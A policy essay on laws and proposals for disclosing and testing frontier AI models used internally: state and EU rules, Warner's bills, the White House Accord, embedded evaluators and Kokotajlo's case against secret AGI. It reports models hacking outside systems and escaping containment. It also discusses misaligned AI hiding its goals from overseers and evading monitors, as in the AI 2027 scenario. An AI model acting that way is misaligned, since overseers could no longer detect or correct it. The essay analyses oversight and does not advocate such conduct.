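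It is less certain that the Act covers a model used only in-house. It applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models, which seems to exclude internal ones. But it also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and Recital 97, an explanatory passage, treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models, because companies connect them to tools and other software before staff rely on them.

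The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but says that models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations. The Act therefore probably covers a large internal model used in the EU. But recitals only guide interpretation, and a company that used the model solely in California would have a good argument that the Act did not apply.

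### Who can safely report a hidden model

If a company leaves a model out of its reports, an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This protection does not cover reports to journalists.

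The whistleblower protection in California's AI law also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works with an unreleased model every day may not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025) criticised these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and using a dangerous model internally may be legal.

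New York's act has no whistleblower section. The EU AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors and former employees.

### The wording behind the gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

In California and New York, a company's framework must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which causes much of the uncertainty about their scope. The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of work or how far the company relies on the results. A company could treat months of use as continued testing and postpone the review. The vagueness matters less for the quarterly summaries, because that duty refers simply to "internal use".

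A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 has a bigger loophole. It would let the Energy Department request a company's code, training data and weights, and would ban companies that don't comply from deploying their models. But it defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a company that kept its model in-house.

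Assessments can go out of date because companies decide which changes require a new or updated report. Under the state laws, a developer's framework explains when the developer considers a model "substantially modified" enough to require a new public report. Under the EU code, a signatory updates its report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its safety case has been "materially undermined". Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it on internal code and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, even though the company could reasonably have called each day's change minor.

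Regulators depend on companies because the state laws require only a "summary", without the underlying test data, and provide no way to check it. For internal models, Kwon and Casper expect EU officials to receive mainly the framework, which the code calls a "high-level description", because the detailed report is due only when a company places a model on the market. This may be too pessimistic, because the detailed report should also be due if Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market.

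Officials who suspect a problem can sometimes demand more information, but only if they know the model exists. Nuclear regulators avoid this difficulty by stationing inspectors at the plants. For AI, Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on, or on the total computing power used to run it. Computing power is easier to verify but is a less precise indicator of risk.

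### A model finished in January and never sold

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code finishes training a model in January 2027, using more than 10^26 operations. Staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin use it for AI research until September, when the company retires it. No outsider uses it, and no reportable incident occurs.

| Law | What the company reveals | To whom | By when | What the public or legislators see |
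|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, had it survived | The training run, protection of the weights, safety test results | Commerce Department | From the planning of the training run | Nothing |
| SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Nothing about this model |
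| RAISE Act | The company's identity, owners and contacts | Department of Financial Services | Before it develops or operates the model in New York | The company's entry on a public list |
| RAISE Act | A summary like California's | Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Nothing, unless the office passes it on |
| EU AI Act, if it applies | That the model exceeds the threshold | European Commission | Two weeks after the company knows this, probably before January | Possibly the model's entry on a public list |
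| EU code of practice | A framework, and arguably a detailed report on the model | AI Office | Framework already on file; any detailed report when the model counts as placed on the market | Little or nothing about this model |

A company that reported by calendar quarter would send each state about three summaries. Neither law requires a summary to name a model or describe its abilities, so an official could read all three without learning that a new model existed. A Californian who read the company's public framework in December and October might find no changes.

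If the company had given the model to a single paying customer in September, both state laws would have required it to publish a report on the model by then. If the same events had taken place in 2026, New York would have received nothing, because its law would not yet have been in force.

### What Charnock and colleagues would have companies disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that companies could answer, publicly or privately, about the models they use internally, including those that customers can also use.

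| Subject | What a company would disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps in ability | Rivals learn of new training runs and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | The models' tasks, and how long they work without human direction | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | Rivals learn how the company works; critics object to light supervision |
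| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models, and how hard staff have tried to defeat the monitoring | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, can learn what to evade |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, how the company responds to incidents | Outsiders can see whether the company would catch misuse by staff | Companies may examine themselves less closely, or point to rivals with weaker rules |

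They would give the public a general account and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company would report after any significant change in how it uses its internal models, or after 90 days, whichever came first. In the example above, officials would hear about the new model by about April and learn roughly how it differed from public ones.

If companies will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four subjects: how the abilities of a company's internal and public models differ, what safeguards it uses, which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews. The last is a good choice because officials can track it over time. If it fell from 90% to 10% in a year, they would know that the company was relying much more on AI to build its next model.

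Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify the answers, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because published frameworks create a record that others can later compare with the facts. But a framework contains few facts about any one model, and a false claim about a secret model may never be discovered. Independent access is a better safeguard. In 2026 four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their strongest internal models, and METR assessed the risks from internal use. Participation was voluntary, so any of the companies could decline next time.

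### Trade secrets, security and paperwork

On trade secrets, companies worry mainly that rivals could learn about a new training run months before release, or see how much computing power a company devotes to AI research. Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle confidential business information. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents if they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. These protections work well for technical details but less well when the secret is that something is possible at all, as with the encryption findings, because a single sentence can reveal it.

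Security is a stronger reason for keeping some reports private. A precise description of a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to get around it, and a state office holding such descriptions from every leading developer would attract spies. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing how companies train models to behave well, which exposes few weaknesses, and restricting access to details of specific filters and monitors. But keeping reports private doesn't make a company secure. Kwon and Casper point out that strong protection for internal models costs money and slows work, so competition encourages companies to skimp on it, and outside reviewers might notice if they do.

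Reporting on a model that changes every day could also produce a lot of paperwork. Hochul made a related complaint that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Charnock and colleagues favour short updates when little has changed and full reports after a big jump in ability. They expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models, but give no estimate. Rapid change is also a reason to report more often, because assessments soon become outdated.

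Disclosure rules can discourage companies from looking for risks. California requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that assesses its internal models less often has less to report. Regulators could reduce this incentive by specifying a minimum set of tests.

California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, recommends mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and more openness about AI that helps build its successors. Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed two laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors, who could do the testing.

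The recommendations are not law, but legislators introduced several AI bills on December 7. One of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been", according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Another, SB 27, would make companies wait before using new models for AI research. Independent testing during training would matter most for the model in the example, because someone outside the company would have examined it before staff began relying on it in January.

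## The Warner bill and the White House Accord: the case for and against mandatory government access

Mandatory testing already had supporters in Congress when California officials recommended it in November. On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass a bill giving the government access to new frontier models before release. The same day, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to check their own models.

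### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. It would also have required them to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those posing an imminent threat to national security.

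Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, saying the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also warned Congress against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner" and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

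The complaint about haste has some merit, because the bill did not yet have a number and differed considerably from one Warner had introduced in July. But Cruz's own committee had already had exactly a year to examine the idea. Senator Josh Hawley's bill on mandatory testing went to that committee on September 29, 2025, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

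Warner's July bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would have required developers to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The NSA could then have offered guidance but could not have blocked a release or ordered changes. The law firm King & Spalding called this a "mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

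| | Warner's July bill | Warner's September bill | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with daily fines | Binding | None |
| Who examines the model or its controls | NSA | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | The company's own teams, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |
| When | At least 21 days before the model enters commerce | At least 45 days before release | During training and deployment |
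| Incident reports to the government | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent national security threats | None |

Cruz was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Semafor considered it the only safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it covered catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a narrower scope than that of Warner's bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in mid-September that would have let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. If this was Cruz's bill, he objected less to the government having such power than to who would hold it.

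By September 29 those talks had stalled too, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Warner promised to keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on November 3.

### Four layers of checks, all arranged by the companies

The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

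*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Staff monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and make sure it doesn't hack into other systems. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all three groups and oversees the fixes.

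Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, but a listed company's auditor also signs an opinion that investors can read. Under the accord, an AI company's auditor reports its findings to the board committee. The company does not promise to publish them, show them to officials or let the government test a model.

The companies that signed already had several of these practices in place (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). OpenAI had an internal mechanism for keeping models under test off the open internet, and the model behind the Hugging Face attack got past it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee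 of independent directors could help in such a case, but only if the warnings reached it and it was willing to overrule management.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vice President JD Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

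The accord has advantages over a bill that didn't pass. The companies could begin at once, and they can revise their methods without waiting for Congress. It also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, so it could become the basis for a statute.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll came before the accord, so it can't show whether the companies' promises reassured the public.

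### The case for mandatory access

The most immediate benefit is time to prepare. Hospitals, power companies and government agencies run software with flaws that a new model may be able to find. If officials get access before release, they can use the model to look for those flaws and warn the people who have to fix them. In a Washington Post article on the day of Warner's request, Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported mandatory testing before deployment for national security reasons.

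Project Glasswing gives some idea of what defenders can do in 45 days, because Anthropic published the first results 45 days after announcing the programme. By then Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but open-source maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws disclosed to them. Many maintainers had been working on those flaws for much less than 45 days, and some of Anthropic's partners had used the model for longer than that. Even so, the results suggest that 45 days is useful to an organisation with a large security team but too short for many others.

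Access also lets someone with no product to sell check a company's claims about its model. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Warner said he wasn't sure that every AI company would have been as responsible, and asked "who can we rely on before this gets released into the wild?", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted mandatory, independent audits. A secret government test would correct only what officials believe, so the public would benefit only if the tester published something, as AISI did with Mythos Preview.

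A law could also treat companies more equally than officials did in 2026. In June Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by private letter, while OpenAI agreed to a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol after talks with the administration. In August Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). With a 45-day rule in law, every developer, including small ones not invited to the White House, would know the timetable before planning a launch.

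How equal the treatment would be depends on which models a law covers. The July bill, in the text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), applied to any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This sensibly focuses on danger, but "could be modified" might cover almost any capable model. Officials would have to decide case by case, with more discretion than the state laws' computing-power thresholds allow.

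Finally, access would give Congress evidence for later laws, but only if the board had to share what it learned. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the September bill, asked the Senate whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. If the board ran the same tests on every company's models for several years, it could answer with data. Its incident reports might also show how often models used inside OpenAI had exceeded their limits, a figure Representative Casar couldn't get from the company.

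The incident deadlines matter for the same reason. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. A 30-day deadline counted from that alert would have fallen on July 27, so it would not have forced an earlier disclosure. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by June 30, but only if OpenAI had recognised the activity as an imminent threat to national security.

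### Objections to access, and the best replies

Each additional holder of a model is another target for thieves. White House officials raised security concerns in April, when they opposed giving more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Government agencies are vulnerable to theft too. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to have come from the NSA, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. The risk of theft is a strong objection to Warner's July bill, because anyone who stole the weights from the NSA could run the model without its developer's controls. It is a much weaker objection to government access in general, because testers can usually work on the company's own computers, so the company doesn't have to hand over the weights.

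Companies and politicians both worry about delay. OpenAI accepted the June preview of GPT-5.6 Sol but did not want such restrictions to become the default, and Cruz stressed competition with China. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks models can complete grows by about a third in 45 days. Holding back each new model for that long would therefore have real drawbacks, including for defenders who want better tools.

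The 45-day review can overlap with a company's own testing. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after making it available to staff, so a review that began at the same time would have added three days. The delay would be longer for a company that normally tests for only two weeks, and frequent updates would be a problem unless the law exempted minor ones. A fixed period is at least easier to plan for than an unexpected order to stop. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner said the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race with China.

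Governments also have difficulty hiring people who can do the work, because they pay less than the companies do. Britain has still built a capable team at its AISI, and Anthropic has offered agencies staff and computing power for tests. Such help is useful, but an agency that relies on a company's engineers to run an evaluation is less able to check the company's claims.

Cruz's objection about the board's authority points to a risk of favouritism or coercion, because an official who can delay a launch can hurt one company and help its rivals. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic had already made Senator Angus King a little sceptical of the June controls. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president. Every decision by a tester under the president's control would raise suspicions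 of unfair treatment, although neither the quarrel nor the donation shows that officials treated a company unfairly.

Warner's supporters can reply that officials already use this kind of power without a law that limits it. A statute could set deadlines, require written reasons and let a company appeal to a court. Cruz's "independent judges" might hear those appeals. The objection therefore justifies changing how the board makes decisions, but it does little to justify keeping the June arrangements.

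Officials might also use the models they are supposed to be testing. A spy agency that receives a model with exceptional hacking skills has an obvious reason to use them against its targets, and the encryption findings raised the same concern about the NSA. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April without a mandatory access law, so blocking such a law wouldn't prevent this. But a company that can refuse access can also attach conditions to it, and a legal duty to provide access would weaken that bargaining position. Congress could address this by forbidding agencies to use a model for operations when they received it for testing.

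The hardest objection to answer is that government testing may reassure people more than it should. Several official and private groups had tested Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers found a way around some of its safeguards. Customers who hear that the government has tested a model may assume it is safe, even if the tester had serious doubts and no power to act on them.

After the June executive order, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety campaign group the Future of Life Institute, said that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government must be able to block systems posing an unacceptable national security risk, according to CGTN (2026). The power to block systems would make a completed test more meaningful, but it would also give officials more opportunity to favour or punish companies. Requiring the tester to publish what it did and did not examine would reduce the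 false reassurance a completed test can give, without adding to officials' power.

### Who in government should see the model?

Much of the disagreement is about which part of the government gets access. Warner's July bill named the NSA, and the September bill named a board in the Commerce Department. Hawley preferred the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

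The NSA has skilled hackers and mathematicians, can compare a model's abilities with secret attacks that companies don't know about, and can start protecting military systems immediately. But it has the strongest motive to keep a discovery for itself, and it can classify whatever it finds. A civilian body such as CAISI can publish more and has less use for a dangerous ability, but it may lack the classified knowledge needed to judge, say, whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct.

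An independent board could set rules for both and decide what to publish. Its independence would depend on who appointed its members, how long they served and whether the president could dismiss them. Cruz's complaint about the Commerce Department has some merit, because a board inside the department would be close to the secretary who ordered the controls on Fable 5. Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but didn't say who might serve on it.

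The administration has since leaned toward the intelligence agencies. In October Trump chose the director of national intelligence to lead the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A security agency could do the secret tests while a civilian body tests everything else and publishes the results. Congressional committees can't test models themselves, but they can ask why an agency delayed one and decide whether the law should change, provided they know about the delay.

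### What the rules on covert action could add

Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. In January 1986 President Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and had the CIA keep them from Congress, which learned of them from the press ten months later. A 1991 law governs covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each one in writing and generally report it to both intelligence committees before it begins.

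In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight people: the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. If the president gives no advance notice, he or she must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The committees can't veto an operation, but they can object in private, and Congress can refuse to fund it.

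A comparable rule for AI could apply whenever an agency restricts or delays a model, or when a company tells it about a capability that seriously affects national security. Under a 48-hour deadline, Commerce could still have acted against Fable 5 without waiting for permission. Senator Mike Rounds, who was still waiting for a briefing after four days, would have received one within two days. The rule would also have shown whether anyone told Congress about the encryption findings before December. A fixed deadline would be better than the word "timely", which presidents and legislators have interpreted very differently.

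The covert action rules also show how little a briefing can achieve. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, who then held Warner's position on the Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on an NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme fully because he couldn't consult his staff. A legislator briefed on a new AI model under the same conditions would know it existed but struggle to evaluate it. An AI rule should therefore let each committee bring at least one technical expert with a security clearance.

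Notification wouldn't inform voters, though it might later if the law also required the government to publish how many models it restricted each year, leaving out their names where necessary.

### The model that never reaches release

The 45 days in Warner's September bill count back from release, so whether and when a developer owes the board access depends on what "release" means. If giving Mythos Preview to Anthropic's partners counted, and the date was April 7, the company would have owed access by February 21, three days before its own staff could use the model. If only general availability counted, the company would never have owed access to the model, because it did not offer it to the public.

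A company could therefore use its most capable model for AI research for a year without telling the board. The incident reports would help somewhat, because unreleased models can also cause incidents, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But a company can report only what it notices, and Anthropic's earliest break-in went undetected for about three months.

The accord applies earlier than the bill because its internal controls begin during training, but it gives officials no access to unreleased models. The bill would give them access only once a company was ready to release a model. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wanted testing before both internal and external deployment. A law could do this by requiring access when a company's staff start to rely on a model and again every few months. Testers would then see many models that never became products, which would require more testing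 staff and make good security even more important.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts can also examine unreleased models without the government taking possession of them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

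OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements avoid several of the problems with government access. The evaluators can study a model while staff are using it, whether or not the company plans to release it. The weights stay with the company, no spy agency gains a new tool, and the president doesn't choose the testers. The public also gets something to read, which the accord does not promise.

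However, Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound better than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. If an agreement lets an assessor examine only one part of OpenAI's work, the assessor could find that part sound and miss a serious problem elsewhere. Redactions can leave readers with conclusions they can't check, as happened with METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Evaluators also can't warn a security agency about what they have seen unless an agreement provides for it.

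Congress could keep the evaluators but remove the companies' power to dismiss them. A bipartisan House draft would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers, with civil penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics called the auditing regime "aggressive" and objected to the data developers would have to share. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, also relies on independent evaluation.

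Even a government-licensed auditor may become reluctant to criticise its customers if it depends on a few rich ones. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit. These reports would help legislators judge how far to trust the audits, even when they could not see the models themselves.

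## The argument against developing advanced AI in secret

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit, argues that secrecy leaves too few people to notice a dangerous mistake and gives those few too much power. He thinks at least ten thousand outside researchers should be able to use AI companies' internal models. At Anthropic, six METR staff can examine such models, with access much like that of the company's own employees.

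### Kokotajlo's argument, step by step

The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kokotajlo defines as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030, and that its leaders will keep it secret for some months. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects a longer delay for AGI, because leaders will fear that an announcement might cause a public backlash, spur rivals to move faster or lead officials to shut the project down. Meanwhile, he expects them to use the system to automate their research and build more powerful ones.

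Companies' behaviour in 2026 only partly fits this prediction. They announced mathematical results quickly, but were less forthcoming with embarrassing news. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan later wrote that the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about a hijacked German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. A company may refuse to answer on its lawyers' advice, so a refusal is weak evidence that it would hide an AGI.

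Kokotajlo also predicts that the company will tell the White House about the project early, even if the company's leaders have bad motives. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already knows, and has agreed to help keep it from China, will probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. In 2026, AI companies did tell US security agencies about their code-breaking progress months before the public heard of it, but they had an ordinary reason to, because the agencies had systems to protect.

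At this point a few dozen employees would be checking whether the system was safe, and only company leaders and some officials would read their reports. Kokotajlo lists decisions this group might face. May the company's lawyers use the AGI to win lawsuits? May its security staff use it to find employees who leak? If the company and the government disagree, which should the AGI obey? Should the company pay for a redesign that would make the system's thoughts easier to monitor but make it less capable?

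Unlike most faults in an AI system, wrong goals might lead the system to hide the problem from its developers. If the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic, and Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few. A small group that wants the project to succeed is badly placed to catch them.

Secrecy would be dangerous even if the AI worked as its developers intended, because they could tell it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a milder temptation, in which leaders who fear prosecution for earlier recklessness ask the AI how to avoid a trial. METR likewise thinks society probably doesn't want a few individuals deciding how to use very powerful AI.

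The claim that serious failures will by their nature stay hidden is hard to test. Kokotajlo gives rough probabilities for different kinds of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that depart from what people want. But he doesn't define some of the categories, and the figures add up to 95%, so they show little more than that he thinks misalignment is likely.

The claim that only a few dozen people would be involved does not describe AI companies today. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview widely before outsiders had it. Outside reviewers, however, are few and work under tight restrictions. A METR staff member writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to tie each question it asked companies to a specific risk, and could not simply ask them to describe their training process in detail. For months only a small group within METR could discuss all the answers, and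 when others joined, they raised many new considerations. This is good evidence that a larger group notices more, but the METR staff who joined were improving an argument about risk, not trying to catch an AI system that was hiding something.

### What Kokotajlo would have companies disclose

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would cause a race that a careless company would win. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China's government would learn of an American AGI anyway. He had also hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but now expects even them to be tempted to abuse it. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, scientists to study them, and the weights to stay secure.

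| Proposal | What outsiders would get | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives promise not to train AGI in secret | A commitment they can hold companies to | The White House Accord, which does not promise public disclosure |
| Companies publish their best internal scores once models pass agreed benchmarks | Knowledge of what internal models can do | OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which included an internal model |
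| At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model in internal use | The ability to test the models and look for faults | METR's access at Anthropic, and OpenAI's four outside assessors |
| Companies publish a safety case (an argument that their work is not endangering people), and employees may criticise it without approval | The company's reasoning, and dissent from people who know the models | Published risk reports, sometimes redacted |

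Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. If 30 employees were checking a model, adding 10,000 researchers would increase the number of people checking it more than 300-fold, which is within his range. The gain in useful work would be smaller, because many of the new researchers would work part-time and know less about the model than the employees.

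Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions. A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thinks this defeats the purpose of disclosure, because whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system holds the power, however many people know about the system. If the company told the president everything, power might just move from the company to the White House. Telling the public can therefore reduce the danger only if people can use courts, elections or new laws to act on what they learn. That would take time, and Kokotajlo's proposals would let them start earlier.

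### The part secrecy plays in *AI 2027*

Earlier in 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how this could happen. In January 2027, a fictional company, OpenBrain, decides not to release its model Agent-2. The company cites the model's dangers, but mainly wants to use it for AI research. Only the immediate team, company leaders, security staff, a few dozen US officials and Chinese spies know everything Agent-2 can do. China steals the model's weights in February.

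By May, the president has seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3. Most academics, journalists, politicians and government employees still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because they can't use the newest models and partly because the truth sounds like science fiction. Britain's AISI doesn't know about Agent-3 because OpenBrain promised to share models with it before deployment, but defined deployment as external release.

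In July the company releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. By September it is using Agent-4 internally and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, a one-month delay in disclosure would hide about four years of ordinary progress.

In October a whistleblower tells the press that Agent-4 may be working against its developers. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. But a Chinese company is only two months behind, so American leaders are afraid to stop. Because of the secrecy, the public learns of the problem when there is very little time to deal with it.

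A scenario such as *AI 2027* can show how secrecy might cause harm but not how likely that harm is, because its writers chose what happens. Kokotajlo's essay refers readers to *AI 2027* for examples of how things could go wrong, but he helped write both, so the scenario adds no independent support. *AI 2027* says that events after 2026 are much harder to predict and that progress through 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. In July 2025, its writers pushed back a central part of their forecast by a year and a half.

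Some real events of 2026 resemble the story. Anthropic withheld a model while using it internally, and AISI had to wait for another model. But Anthropic announced the model it withheld, published a long system card and gave partners access, whereas OpenBrain kept Agent-2 almost entirely secret. The resemblances don't make it more likely that a model like Agent-4 will turn against its developers.

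### What Congress and Stalin knew about the atomic bomb

Kokotajlo also compares secret AI development to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He writes that the project's leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut its funding, but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union.

Officials at first paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 they needed more, and in February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and the scientist Vannevar Bush told three House leaders, including Speaker Sam Rayburn, what the project was for. Four senators learned of it in June. *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, puts the total at seven or eight legislators.

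The leaders helped hide $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson searched the records of the floor debates and found no real discussion of it. Elmer Thomas, one of the senators who knew, wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting.

Many other members knew that something large was under way. On February 25, 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the project employed 120,000 people and that members had heard about it from their constituents. Two weeks earlier, he had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion, then declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

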